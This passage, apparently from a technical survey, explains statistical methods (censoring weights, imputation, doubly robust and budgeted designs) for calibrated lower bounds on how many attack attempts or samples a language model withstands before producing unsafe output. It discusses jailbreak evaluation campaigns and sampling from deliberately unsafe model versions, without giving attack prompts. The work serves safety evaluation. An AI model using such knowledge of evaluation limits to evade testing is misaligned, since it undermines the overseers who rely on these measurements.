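Suppose there were 100 runs with biology goals and 100 with general goals, and the model failed in 60 of each. In the other 40 biology runs, the attackers gave up within five attempts, before any biology run had failed. In the other 40 general runs, they continued past attempt 50. The candidate bounds are 20 attempts for biology goals and 8 for general goals, and the model failed before them in 5 biology runs and 6 general ones. The naive calculation also counts the 40 biology runs that stopped early as misses, which gives an error rate of 51 in 200, or 25.5%. Using only the failed runs gives 11 in 120, or 9.2%, so the candidates are acceptable for a 90% bound.

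Davidov and colleagues call this *focused* calibration. It overestimates the error rate for the general goals as 6 in 60. Every run there lasted to attempt 8 unless the model failed first, so the rate is 6 in 100. Their second version, *fused* calibration, uses all runs for the kinds of goal where the naive estimate is lower and only the failed runs elsewhere. A classifier fitted on the training set makes the choice. In the example, the estimate becomes (5/0.6 + 6)/200, or 7.2%, which allows higher bounds. If the classifier chooses badly, the bound is lower than necessary but still valid, since both estimates err upwards.

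None of this helps when quitting and failing follow the same pattern. If both have constant hazards, abandoned runs and failed runs have the same distribution of logged times. In the earlier example where the model and the attackers each lasted 100 attempts on average, the focused and naive bounds would therefore both settle at 5.3, although the ideal bound is 10.5. Focused calibration also needs failures. Llama 3.2 failed in only 6 of Topol's 60 runs, so the bound would rest on six runs with a weight of about ten each. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are hard to estimate when most runs stop early.

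The guarantee holds for logs of finite size. With probability at least 1 − δ over the log, coverage is at least 1 − α minus an error term, which is the sum of the average relative error of the weights and an allowance for sampling. With 1,000 calibration runs, δ = 0.1 and exact weights all equal to 1, the allowance is about 13 percentage points, so a nominal 90% bound has a guaranteed coverage of about 77%. Larger weights lower the guaranteed coverage further.

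Coverage in simulations was much better than that. Davidov and colleagues simulated six settings 50 times each, with 1,000 calibration points and a target of 90%. The naive, focused and fused bounds all reached the target in every setting, and the fused bounds were the highest. The failure-time model without calibration missed it in three settings. On six real datasets, the fused bounds were usually about as high as the better of the other two.

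### Filling in the missing stopping points

Sesia and Svetnik instead turn the log back into one with known stopping points. They fit two models on the training set, one for T and one for C, using any survival method. To model C, the evaluator swaps the labels, so that quitting counts as the event and a failure by the tested model counts as censoring.

The log already contains the stopping point C for an abandoned run. For a run that failed at attempt 7, the evaluator draws a stopping point at random from the fitted distribution of C for runs with the same features, restricted to values above 7. If the stopping model is exactly right and stopping is conditionally independent, the completed log has the same distribution as a log with real stopping points. The evaluator can then apply either the fixed or the adaptive cutoff.

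Suppose the cutoff is 20, and 60% of attackers who get past attempt 7 on this type of goal last until attempt 20. The run that failed at attempt 7 then has a 60% chance of staying in the calibration set. If it stays, it receives the usual weight of 1 / P(C ≥ 20 | X = x). Its average weight over many draws is

P(C ≥ 20 | X = x) / P(C > 7 | X = x) × 1 / P(C ≥ 20 | X = x) = 1 / P(C > 7 | X = x).

This is one divided by the chance that such a run would still be going after attempt 7, which is essentially the weight Mao uses directly. Because the draws are random, two analyses of the same log can give slightly different bounds.

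The guarantee is asymptotic and averages over possible logs. Sesia and Svetnik also derive bounds for finite logs but describe them as too loose to be useful on their own. If the evaluator relies on the stopping model, the model's error in the distribution of the imputed values has to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of calibration runs. The requirement is this strict because each of the n runs is another chance for the completed log to differ from a real one. If the error shrinks with the inverse square root of the training set's size, as it does for simple parametric models, the training set has to grow faster than n².

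Qi, Yu and Greiner (2024), in *Conformalized Survival Distributions*, instead fill in the missing failure times, which are what the evaluator wants to know. They replace each censored time with a best guess from a Kaplan–Meier curve. For example, a run abandoned at attempt 10 can get the average time to failure of runs that survive ten attempts. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring*, object that this gives up conformal prediction's main attraction, its robustness to a wrong model, because the evaluator would be checking predictions against other predictions. In simulations by Davidov and colleagues, Qi, Yu and Greiner's method missed its coverage target in the same three settings as the uncalibrated model.

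### The doubly robust theorem

All these methods combine a model of failure times with some model of stopping. Theorem 2 of Candès and colleagues gives conditions under which only one of the two models needs to be good. The theorem applies to the fixed-cutoff method with known stopping points and assumes conditionally independent censoring.

Let c(x) be P(C ≥ c0 | X = x), and let q(x) be the true α-quantile of min(T, c0) for runs with features x. The estimates from the training set are ĉ(x) and q̂(x). The cutoff must not depend on the calibration set, and both 1/c(X) and 1/ĉ(X) need a finite moment of some order above 1, which prevents huge weights from being too common. As the training and calibration sets grow, coverage then tends to a limit of at least 1 − α if at least one of these conditions holds:

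- The weights converge: E|1/ĉ(X) − 1/c(X)| → 0.
- The predictions converge: E[|q̂(X) − q(X)| / ĉ(X)] → 0 and E[|q̂(X) − q(X)| / c(X)] → 0. In addition, survival must decline steadily just beyond q(x), so that for small ε the probability of reaching q(x) + ε lies between 1 − α − b₂ε and 1 − α − b₁ε for some constants b₂ > b₁ > 0, as long as q(x) + ε is below the cutoff.

Good weights suffice because they restore the right mix of features. To see why good predictions suffice, take the earlier log in which 80 biology runs and 20 general runs were long enough to keep. If the predicted 10% points are correct for both types, the model should fail before them in about 8 of the biology runs and 2 of the general ones. The weighted error rate is then 10% whatever weights the two types receive, so calibration corrects almost nothing and the reported bound stays close to q(x).

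An evaluator who assigned the caps at random therefore gets valid average coverage from the design, even if they use a Cox model for the predictions and that model is wrong. If the Cox model is right, coverage is also close to 90% for each kind of run separately. No method can guarantee this without assumptions. Another theorem in the same paper shows that if a bound has guaranteed coverage at every value of a continuous feature, for all possible failure-time distributions, then it must be zero with probability at least 1 − α.

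The two conditions give very different assurances for a log of limited size. With weights rescaled to average 1, the shortfall in coverage is at most ½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|, the limit described earlier. When the evaluator relies on the predictions instead, the limit in a simple case (weights with finite variance) is

B × { (log n / n)^(1/3) + (E[ŵ(X) Δ(X)])^(1/3) + (E[w(X) Δ(X)])^(1/2) },

where Δ(x) is the prediction error |q̂(x) − q(x)| and B is a constant whose value the theorem does not give. With n = 1,000, the first term alone is 0.19 before multiplication by B. The result shows that the shortfall eventually disappears, but it doesn't give the evaluator a usable number.

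The steady-decline condition suits a T measured in hours, but survival measured in attempts falls in jumps. The prediction half of the theorem therefore holds only approximately for logs that count attempts, and the approximation should be better when the risk at each attempt is small.

### How later methods obtain the property

The weights in focused and fused calibration depend only on the features. If the failure-time model is right, then at level a, at least a fraction a of the failed runs with any given features fail before their candidate bounds. The error rate is therefore at least a however the features are weighted, so wrong weights cannot lead the procedure to choose a level much above α.

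Imputation needs an extra step because a wrong stopping model does more harm there. The stopping model influences which failed runs stay in the calibration set, and its errors can affect early and late failures differently. The remaining runs may then have the wrong distribution of T even for fixed features, and calibrating on them could spoil the bound even when the failure-time model is correct. Sesia and Svetnik therefore report the smaller of the calibrated bound and the uncalibrated prediction q̂(x). They found that this often changes little in practice because the calibrated bound is usually already smaller.

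Other methods use each model to correct the other. They draw on semiparametric theory, which deals with estimating a single quantity, such as an error rate, without assuming a particular shape for the whole distribution. A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose 100 runs reach attempt 10 unbroken, a random half of them continue to attempt 20, and the model fails in 10 of those 50. The failure-time model predicts that a share m of the runs will fail in this stretch, and the stopping model puts the chance of continuing at g. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is

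m + (1/100) × Σ (Y − m) / g,

where the sum runs over the 50 runs that continued and Y is 1 if the model failed and 0 otherwise. The correct values are m = 0.2 and g = 0.5.

| Predicted failure rate m | Assumed chance of continuing g | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.5 (right) | 0.20 |
| 0.2 (right) | 0.8 (wrong) | 0.20 |
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.8 (wrong) | 0.275 |

With both models wrong, the estimate is much closer to the truth than the prediction of 0.4. The remaining error of 0.075 is the prediction error, 0.2, times the relative error in the weights, 0.375. Because the two errors multiply, the estimate can be good even when both models are mediocre.

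*Doubly Robust and Efficient Calibration of Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Farina, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Kuchibhotla, 2025) uses this theory to calibrate lower bounds. Its basic weight for a failed run is one divided by the probability that a run with the same features would not have been stopped before the time of that failure. Unlike the focused weights, this weight depends on T, so it also corrects for the excess of early failures. The doubly robust version adds a correction from the failure-time model, as in the example. *Training-Set Conditionally Valid Prediction Sets with Right-Censored Data* (Si and Qiu, 2025) uses a one-step estimator, which adds the average correction once to the error rate implied by the fitted models.

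Both guarantees are asymptotic. Si and Qiu's applies to the bound computed from the evaluator's actual training set, rather than to an average over all possible training sets. More recently, Ren, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Survival Counterfactuals Prediction for General Right-Censored Data*, found a way to turn this kind of log back into a weighted conformal problem. Their guarantee concerns the error rate itself, without "with probability 1 − δ", and their method is also doubly robust.

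### Limits of the doubly robust property

The doubly robust property means that only one of two estimates needs to be good, but in either case the guarantee normally depends on conditionally independent censoring. It therefore protects against less than its name suggests. Candès and colleagues leave informative stopping to future research, and Davidov and colleagues say the effect of violating the assumption still needs study.

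Even exact weights don't correct the bound when the assumption fails. Suppose the most stubborn attackers are also the least skilled, and the log records neither trait. They supply most of the long runs, and the model lasts longer against them than against other attackers. If the evaluator knows exactly what share of runs with each type of goal reaches the cutoff, the weights restore the right balance between biology and general goals. But within each type, the kept runs still come disproportionately from unskilled attackers, so the bound is too high.

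A correct failure-time model doesn't necessarily help either. Against the weak attackers, the tested model fails before the true 10% point in fewer than 10% of runs. Calibration then raises the bound until 10% of the kept runs fail before it, so coverage across all attackers drops below 90%, and the evaluator would have done better without calibration.

Reporting the smaller of the two bounds prevents this particular error. If L′ is the calibrated bound, then for every kind of run

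P(T ≥ min(L′(x), q̂(x)) | X = x) ≥ P(T ≥ q̂(x) | X = x).

If the failure-time model is right, the right-hand side is at least 1 − α. The inequality holds without any assumptions about the stopping points, regardless of why the attackers stopped. If the model is only roughly right and q̂(X) alone would cover, say, 87% of future runs, the smaller bound still covers at least 87%.

The failure-time model, whether a Cox model, a survival forest or a Kaplan–Meier curve, estimates the hazard at attempt 30 from the runs still going at attempt 30. If those runs belong mostly to weak attackers, the estimated hazard is too low and q̂(x) is too high. The calibrated bound is too high for the same reason, so the smaller of the two may still be too high. Because the model and the calibration set have the same bias, conformal calibration may not provide its intended protection against a bad model.

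The doubly robust property offers real protection if the evaluator learns the failure times from better data, such as a pilot study in which every attacker has to continue up to a long fixed cap. Sesia and Svetnik do not require the training runs to come from the same population as the calibration runs, so the evaluator could fit the failure-time model on the pilot and calibrate on the larger log. For the model to be right, the pilot must be large enough and its attackers similar enough to future ones. However, the final bound can never exceed the pilot model's prediction, so calibrating on the larger log cannot correct a model that is too pessimistic.

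### Tests of the methods in 2026

In *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds*, Hong (2026) tested the imputation method on data from cancer patients, using survival models that predict time to death from microscope images of tumours. The main comparison covered five types of cancer and 450 trained models. Hong used the fixed-cutoff version, with the smaller-of-two step and a target coverage of 90%.

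| Cancer type | Naive: estimated coverage | Naive: median bound (days) | Imputation: estimated coverage | Imputation: median bound (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, clear cell | 94.9% | 135 | 91.3% | 313 |
| Kidney, papillary | 99.5% | 54 | 98.5% | 253 |
| Lung | 94.4% | 39 | 92.2% | 109 |
| Stomach | 95.9% | 43 | 93.3% | 89 |
| Uterus | 98.4% | 140 | 98.2% | 286 |

The imputation bounds were about two to five times as long. But when Hong averaged the bounds for each patient and compared the means, the gain was only 7 days for lung cancer (95% interval −24 to +35) and 174 days for clear cell kidney cancer (137 to 212). For papillary kidney cancer, setting the cutoff below the median stopping point shortened the median bound by 111 days, and setting it above shortened the bound by 172 days.

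Coverage on real patients can only be estimated, because many were still alive when their follow-up ended. Hong therefore also ran simulations with known event times and little censoring. Over 20 repeats, coverage was 91.3% for the imputation method and 95.1% for the naive bound.

These results provide little evidence about feature-dependent weights. Hong modelled stopping in each real cohort with a single Kaplan–Meier curve, which gave every patient the same weight, and estimated coverage with the same kind of curve. If follow-up depended on the patients' features, the bounds and the coverage estimates could share an error.

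In an exploratory analysis, Hong split each cohort into thirds by predicted risk and estimated coverage within each third. All 15 estimates were below 90%, from 25% for low-risk papillary kidney cancer to 80% for high-risk clear cell kidney cancer. These estimates are doubtful evidence of the undercoverage Hong infers, because the formula divides by the total weight of everyone in the group and so counts patients whose follow-up ended before their bound as misses. In the group with 25% estimated coverage, fewer than one patient in nine died on average and the median bound was 1,356 days, so short follow-up could produce such a low estimate even if the bounds were valid.

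In *When does conformal calibration need censoring weights?*, Yang and Zhao (2026) examined the weights directly in a related problem. Their method predicts which of several events, if any, will happen to a person by a fixed date. It outputs a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. A red-team version could predict which type of safeguard will fail first within 20 attempts, with "none" as one of the answers. The evaluator would know the answer only if the model failed before the attacker stopped or the run lasted all 20 attempts.

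Calibrating without weights on only the people with known answers sometimes gave too little coverage, even when the predicted probabilities were exactly right. When 22% of people were event-free at the chosen date, coverage was 87.2% over 200 simulations. When 54% were event-free, it was between 90.5% and 93.8%, depending on the amount of censoring. Correct weights kept it between 90.1% and 90.5%. Without weights, people who have no event are under-represented, because their answers are known only if they stay under observation until the final date. If "none" is a rare answer, it is also hard to predict, and leaving out some of these hard cases makes the prediction sets too small. If it is common and easy to predict, leaving some out makes the sets too large.

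Yang and Zhao found that the number of runs that stop early doesn't provide a reliable rule of thumb. In one design with predictions that understated the chance of "none", unweighted coverage was 89.7% with 40% censoring and 92.0% with 70%. More censoring can make an existing error worse or happen to offset it.

Badly chosen weights can work no better than no weights. In another simulation, 40% of people belonged to a group with only a 10% chance of being followed until the final date, and 30% of this group were still event-free then. The rest had a 90% chance of being followed, and 95% were still event-free. Weights from a single Kaplan–Meier curve for everyone gave 82.9% coverage, the same as no weights, while weights estimated separately for each group gave 95.0%. Although the predicted probabilities were exactly right, the single curve could not restore the balance between the groups.

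The results without weights don't carry over directly to lower bounds on T. For lower bounds, calibrating on failed runs is conservative within each kind of run, and Yang and Zhao note that Farina and colleagues found coverage above the target in every setting when they calibrated on failed runs without weights. But an imbalance between kinds of run can affect either problem, as it did in the earlier example with unequal caps.

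Correct weights also need enough data. When Yang and Zhao let 30% of people have a lower chance of being followed than their method assumes, coverage dropped from 89.8% to 88.3% overall and to 82.6% among those people. A standard cap on extreme weights never took effect, because the single fitted curve averaged over the problem group and produced no weights extreme enough to trigger it.

Yang and Zhao prove a limit on how far errors in the stopping model can lower coverage, but the limit depends on the true stopping probabilities, so an evaluator cannot calculate it from the log. In their simulations it ranged from 0.4 to 23.7 percentage points. But for the one real stopping mechanism they studied, in a US cancer registry, replacing the single curve with a model that used patients' features changed overall coverage by only 0.1 points, and the single curve came slightly closer to the target.

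## Budgets fixed before the run begins

When the attacker is a program, the evaluator can draw each run's stopping point before the run starts, using only the features X. Then T ⊥ C | X holds by design, and the evaluator knows the inverse-censoring weights exactly and doesn't have to estimate them. The evaluator still has to decide how to allocate a limited number of attempts so that the bounds are as informative as possible.

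### One cap, a random cap or a cap for each prompt

Most benchmarks use a single cap, as Talokar and colleagues and Topol did. Tests of iterative attacks, in which a program keeps rewriting a request, usually stop at the first success or at a maximum number of queries, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes. With a single cap, the lower bound requires no weights, but it cannot exceed the cap.

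Setting unequal caps across prompts lets the evaluator check larger bounds with the same average budget. The table compares four designs that each allow ten responses per prompt on average. The entries are the weights that a usable run receives when the evaluator checks a candidate bound of 10, 25 or 100.

| Design | Bound of 10 | Bound of 25 | Bound of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10 for every prompt | 1 | unusable | unusable |
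| Random cap, with a 1 in 10 chance of stopping after each response | 2.6 | 12.5 | about 34,000 |
| Cap of 25 with probability 0.4, otherwise skip the prompt | 2.5 | 2.5 | unusable |
| Cap of 100 with probability 0.1, otherwise skip the prompt | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The random cap in the second row follows a geometric distribution. It can reach any length, but it reaches 100 only about three times in 100,000, so a calibration set of ordinary size would contain no such run. If the evaluator knows roughly which bounds are worth checking, running a few prompts all the way and skipping the rest is far more efficient. Those bounds differ between prompts, so the cap should depend on the prompt, which conditional independence allows.

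Drawing caps at random is not enough if the attacker can see them. *MT-JailBench* (2026) explains that a larger budget gives the attacker in a multi-turn attack more chances to recover from refusals and abandon unpromising approaches. Its restricted setting allows ten interactions in total, three retries per turn and no restarts. The limit of ten interactions could serve as a cap, but the rules on retries and restarts change the attack itself. Similarly, if a program plans around its budget, the first ten attempts of a 50-attempt run may differ from a run capped at ten. T then depends on C even though C was drawn at random. Hiding the cap from the attacking program prevents this.

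### Time-to-unsafe-sampling

The fullest treatment of such designs is *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, which Davidov, Feldman, Freidkin and Romano presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026. Here a run consists of repeated responses to one prompt, and an automatic judge labels each response safe or unsafe. If Y_j is 1 when response j is unsafe and 0 otherwise, the *time-to-unsafe-sampling* is

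T = min{ j ≥ 1 : Y_j = 1 }.

If the responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, T has a geometric distribution, so knowing its distribution is equivalent to knowing p. A few responses are of little use for estimating p when failures are rare. If p is one in a million, only about one in 100,000 sets of ten responses would include an unsafe one, while the ideal 90% lower bound on T is about 105,000 responses. When responses depend on earlier ones, there may be no single p to estimate, but T still has a clear meaning.

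Davidov and colleagues calibrate on n prompts with a total budget of B responses. The caps must satisfy

E[ C_1 + … + C_n | X_1, …, X_n ] ≤ B.

This keeps the expected total of the caps within B, but the total in a single draw can exceed it. The runs usually use fewer responses than the caps allow because each run ends as soon as the model fails. B also excludes the responses used to train the prediction method, which can outnumber those it covers. After calibration, computing a bound for a new prompt takes one prediction and no further sampling, so a provider could use the bound to limit how often a user may regenerate an answer.

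### Calibration with known weights

The procedure simplifies the adaptive-cutoff method of Gui and colleagues and uses the same candidate bounds q_a(x) and weights w_a(x) = 1 / P(C ≥ q_a(x) | X = x). Because the evaluator chose the distribution of C, the weights are known numbers, and the estimated error rate is

α̂(a) = (1/n) Σ w_a(X_i) · 1{T_i < q_a(X_i) ≤ C_i}.

Gui and colleagues divide by the total weight of the usable runs, which helps when the weights are only estimates. With exact weights, the evaluator can divide by the number of prompts, including those skipped. For a prompt with features x, the expected contribution to the sum is

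w_a(x) × P(C ≥ q_a(x) | X = x) × P(T < q_a(x) | X = x) = P(T < q_a(x) | X = x).

The first two factors cancel, so the estimate is right on average. The evaluator then chooses the level using the same rule as Gui and colleagues.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the log, the resulting bound satisfies

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α − √( (2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ) / n ),

where γ is the largest weight that any prompt can receive. The prompts must be independent draws from the population that future prompts will come from. The guarantee holds for any language model and any prediction method, however inaccurate, but large weights quickly weaken it. With 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the error term is 13 percentage points if every weight is 1, 17 points if weights can reach 2, and 69 points if they can reach 10. A nominal 90% bound would then have a guaranteed coverage of only 21%.

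That is a worst case, and the typical error depends on the average weight, w̄. If the model fails before the candidate bound with the same probability κ for every prompt, the variance of α̂(a) is (κw̄ − κ²)/n. With κ = 0.1 and 1,000 prompts, the standard deviation is about 0.9 points for an average weight of 1 and 3.1 points for an average weight of 10. A good design therefore keeps the average weight low and avoids extreme individual weights.

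### Why the responses may depend on each other but the cap may not depend on them

Responses within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the calculation above uses only one failure time per run. A chatbot's second answer may build on its first, and a jailbreaking program may rewrite its prompt after every refusal. The calculation does require T and C to be independent given X, which holds when the cap is drawn before the first response.

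Changing the cap in response to the outputs voids the bound's coverage guarantee. Suppose 100 prompts of the same kind are each run for ten responses, none of them unsafe. Fifty of the runs contain borderline responses, and the other 50 contain only bland ones. If all the runs continued to response 20, the model would produce an unsafe response in 20 of the borderline runs and 2 of the bland ones, or 22% overall.

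If an evaluator can continue only half of the runs and chooses them at random in advance, they should expect 11 failures. Each failure has a weight of 2, so the estimate is 22%, which is correct. If the evaluator instead continues the 50 borderline runs because they look likely to fail, the estimate is 40% and the bound will be too low. If a content filter shuts down every run with borderline responses, only the bland runs continue, the estimate is 4%, and the bound will be too high, which is a worse error.

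Ending a run when the model fails is harmless because the log still contains the budget cap that the evaluator drew beforehand. Evaluators can also adjust budgets during a run and correct for it, but the correction requires weights that account for the earlier responses.

### Running a prompt all the way or not at all

For their main design, Davidov and colleagues first choose the highest level they expect to need, a_max. They suggest 20% for a 90% bound, which leaves some room for overly pessimistic predictions. If the right level turns out to be higher still, the bound is lower than necessary but remains valid. They also set a ceiling M on the length of any run. The target length for a prompt is then

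f(x) = min(q_a(x), M), with a = a_max.

Responses beyond f(x) would not affect the calibration, and a shorter run could help only with lower levels. So the evaluator runs prompt i up to f(X_i) with probability π_i and otherwise skips it. The weight is 1/π_i at every level up to a_max. To minimise the average weight, the evaluator solves

minimise (1/n) Σ 1/π_i, subject to Σ f(X_i) π_i ≤ B and 0 < π_i ≤ 1.

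A small increase in π_i reduces the total weight at a rate of 1/π_i² and costs f(X_i) responses per unit of probability. At the optimum, the reduction per response must be the same for all prompts with π_i below 1, since otherwise moving some of the budget would help. This gives

π_i = min(1, k / √f(X_i)),

with k chosen to use up the budget. A prompt with a target four times as long gets half the chance of a run, as long as neither probability has reached 1.

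Suppose prompts A, B and C have target lengths of 4, 16 and 64 responses. Running all three would take 84 responses, and the budget is 40. The evaluator runs each prompt with probability k divided by the square root of its target length, so the expected number of responses, ignoring the limit of 1 on probabilities, is 2k + 4k + 8k = 14k. Setting this to 40 gives k = 2.86 and a probability of 1.43 for A, which is impossible. The evaluator therefore runs A for certain, which uses 4 responses, and divides the other 36 between B and C. Now 12k = 36, so k = 3, and the probabilities are 3/4 for B and 3/8 for C.

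| Rule | Chances for A, B and C | Average weight | Largest weight | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 1, 0.75, 0.375 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 40 |
| Same chance for every prompt | 0.476 each | 2.10 | 2.10 | 40 |
| Same share of the budget for every prompt | 1, 0.83, 0.21 | 2.33 | 4.80 | 30.7 |

Equal shares waste part of the budget because prompt A cannot use all of its 13.3 responses. With equal chances, the largest weight is smaller than under the optimised rule, so the worst-case guarantee is slightly better. The optimised rule is designed to make the estimate less variable, and the ceiling M limits extreme weights. Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule's largest weight is at most the larger of nM/B and 1. Here the limit is 3 × 64 / 40 = 4.8.

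Three prompts are too few for a useful bound, so suppose there are 80 of each type and a budget of 3,200. If the draw matches the probabilities exactly, the evaluator runs 80 prompts of type A, 60 of type B and 30 of type C, with weights of 1, 4/3 and 8/3. At one level the candidate bounds are 3, 10 and 40, and the model fails before them in 6, 6 and 3 runs. The estimated error rate is

(6 × 1 + 6 × 4/3 + 3 × 8/3) / 240 = 22/240, or 9.2%.

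At the next level, the candidates are 3, 12 and 48, with 6, 7 and 4 failures. The estimate is 26/240, or 10.8%. If the lower levels also pass, the 90% bounds are 3, 10 and 40 responses.

### Experiments on synthetic and real prompts

Davidov and colleagues first tested the design on 100,000 synthetic prompts with known failure probabilities. For 90% of them, the chance of an unsafe response was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. For the rest, it was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. They used 45,000 prompts for training, 45,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing, and repeated the random draws of caps and failure times 20 times. The prediction method's predictions were poor because it had only 500 responses for each training prompt, and most of those prompts would have produced no unsafe response in 500 tries.

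The real data came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences. Each prompt was the first half of a sentence, which Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, had to complete. A completion counted as unsafe if Detoxify, an automatic classifier, gave it a toxicity score above 0.5. Half of the prompts were for training, a fifth each for calibration and testing, and the rest for validation. The experiment used about 30 million responses, roughly 25 million of them for training, at 500 per training prompt.

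The target was 90% coverage in both experiments.

| Scheme | Synthetic prompts | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without calibration | coverage too low | coverage too high, bounds needlessly low |
| Random geometric cap | far too low with small budgets, too high with large ones | too low and erratic with small budgets |
| Run or skip, equal shares of the budget | near 90% with medium and large budgets, but erratic | not tested |
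| Run or skip, equal shares and a ceiling M | near 90% | not tested |
| Run or skip, optimised chances and a ceiling M | near 90%, with the least variation | near 90%, with little variation |

The uncalibrated predictions were too optimistic about the synthetic prompts and too pessimistic about the real ones, and the optimised scheme corrected both errors. On the synthetic data, its bounds approached both the ideal values and the bounds from ordinary conformal calibration with every run continued until failure as the budget grew.

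The ceiling explains part of this growth. In the main synthetic experiments, Davidov and colleagues set M to ten times the average budget per prompt, so that the weights could not exceed 10. With an average budget of ten responses, no bound could exceed 100. About 97% of the synthetic runs would last that long, so coverage at this budget must have been well above the target, even though the paper describes it as close to 90% throughout. On the real prompts the weight limit was 2, so the highest possible bound rose from 20 responses at an average budget of 10 to 2,400 at an average of 1,200.

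On the synthetic data, with the average budget fixed at 1,000, Davidov and colleagues found that raising the limit on the weights gave higher bounds but made coverage vary more. Coverage varied about as much under the optimised scheme with a limit of 100 as under equal shares with a limit of 10, but the optimised scheme's bounds were much higher.

Both sets of results are better than the theorem guarantees. With δ = 0.1, the error term is about 10 points for the synthetic data and 4 points for the real data, so the guaranteed coverage is about 80% and 86%, respectively. The real experiment had only five repetitions, all with the same division of the prompts, so its small variation reflects the random caps and responses, not which prompts were used for calibration. For the synthetic data, Davidov and colleagues also tried 20 different divisions and got similar results.

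The experiments measure toxicity by repeatedly sampling responses to an unchanged prompt. Unlike in a human attack campaign, nobody is pursuing a goal, and no response shapes the next attempt. The experiments show that the calibration works when a program generates the runs and follows the assigned caps. They do not estimate how long any model would withstand a skilled person, who may change tactics, carry lessons from one run to the next or give up before the cap.

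### The price of deciding in advance

A fixed design uses much of its budget on runs that are unlikely to end in failure. In the example with 240 prompts, type C accounts for 1,920 of the 3,200 budgeted responses, although the model lasts longest on those prompts. If the first 20 responses to one of them are all bland, the evaluator still has to sample up to 44 more. Stopping there would save money but make the cap depend on the outputs.

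The evaluator can, however, learn from one run before planning the next. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) applies the run-or-skip design to a stream of tasks to get an upper bound on how many interactions an AI agent needs to complete each one. Before a task begins, the paper's method, PROBE, uses the results of earlier tasks to set the bound and the probability of running the task up to that bound. The decision is still independent of how the current run will turn out. When PROBE skips a task, it updates the next bound using a model's estimate of the chance that the current bound was too low. It corrects for errors in these estimates when it runs a task.

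Maor Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following. It came closer to the 90% coverage target than a simpler online method with inverse-censoring weights, and its bounds were tighter. The guarantee applies to average coverage over the stream and is loose for short streams. For 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.1, the allowance for chance alone is about 7 percentage points even if PROBE runs every task, and about 22 if some tasks have only a 10% chance of being run.

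Even with better planning, the bounds still have a ceiling, M. The weights are at most nM/B, so to keep them from exceeding γ, the evaluator can set M no higher than γ times the average budget per prompt. With γ = 10 and an average budget of 1,200 responses per prompt, M can be at most 12,000. The ideal 90% bounds for the safest tenth of the synthetic prompts range from about 10,500 to 105,000 responses, so most of them are above the ceiling however good the predictions are.

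*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how to study rare failures without enormous runs. The method samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, which produce harmful outputs more often, and uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of those outputs under the original model. An evaluator can convert the resulting per-query probability into a time to failure if repeated responses are independent, but not if an attacker adapts each attempt to the last.

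## Budgets that react to the run

Most evaluators would stop a run after ten flat refusals in a row, even if the protocol allowed 60 attempts, and spend the money on more promising runs. Stopping runs this way breaks conditional independence given X, but the evaluator can correct for it if the decisions depend only on the log and every run keeps a known chance of continuing.

Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs with the same features, and the model withstands the first ten attempts in all of them. In 60 runs it gives only flat refusals, while in the other 40 it wavers at least once. The evaluator continues 12 randomly chosen runs from the 60 and all of the other 40.

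| First ten responses | Runs | Continued to attempt 20 | Failed by attempt 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusals only | 60 | 12 | 3 |
| Some wavering | 40 | 40 | 16 |

The stopping point now carries information about the time to failure. A run with C = 10 must have had only flat refusals, and judging by the 12 such runs that continued, about 25% of them fail by attempt 20. Of the 52 runs with C = 20, 19 (36.5%) failed. Under conditional independence the two rates would be equal apart from chance. X cannot explain the gap, because all 100 runs have the same features. A Kaplan–Meier curve also gives a failure rate of 36.5%, because it assumes the 48 stopped runs would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the 52 that continued.

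The log does contain what the evaluator needs for a repair. Among the flat-refusal runs, chance alone decided which continued, so each of the 12 can stand for five. The wavering runs stand only for themselves. The weighted failure rate is

(3 × 5 + 16 × 1) / 100 = 31%.

### One weight for a chain of decisions

An evaluator may review a run many times, so the general rule needs a probability for each decision. Let H_j be everything logged up to attempt j, including the features, the prompts, the responses and the judge's scores. Let g_j(H_j) be the probability that the evaluator continues the run past attempt j if the model has not yet failed. *History-conditional independence* means that

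P(continue past j | H_j, T, all later responses) = g_j(H_j).

Given the log so far, the decision to continue a run must be independent of the time to failure, T, and of the responses the model would give if the run went on. A program that decides using only the log and a random number generator satisfies this condition by design. The condition can fail if an engineer stops runs after reading private reasoning by the model that the log omits.

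A run that would fail at attempt T shows up as a failure only if it gets through every earlier decision. Given the whole run as it would have unfolded, the probability of this is

G = P(C ≥ T | whole run) = g_1(H_1) × g_2(H_2) × … × g_{T−1}(H_{T−1}).

Each factor is the chance of passing one decision after passing all the earlier ones. History-conditional independence lets the evaluator calculate it from the log up to that point. The weight of a failed run is 1/G. A run that would fail has probability G of appearing as a failure and then counts 1/G times, so on average it counts once. The estimated error rate of a candidate bound q is therefore

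α̂(q) = (1/n) Σ 1{T_i < q, T_i ≤ C_i} / G_i,

and its average over repeated experiments is P(T < q).

The product ends at the failure. With caps drawn in advance, an evaluator can divide by the chance of reaching q even for a run that failed long before q. When the budget reacts to the run, that chance is undefined for such a run, because it would depend on reactions to responses the model never gave. Mao's weights also end at the failure, but Mao assumes stopping depends only on the starting features.

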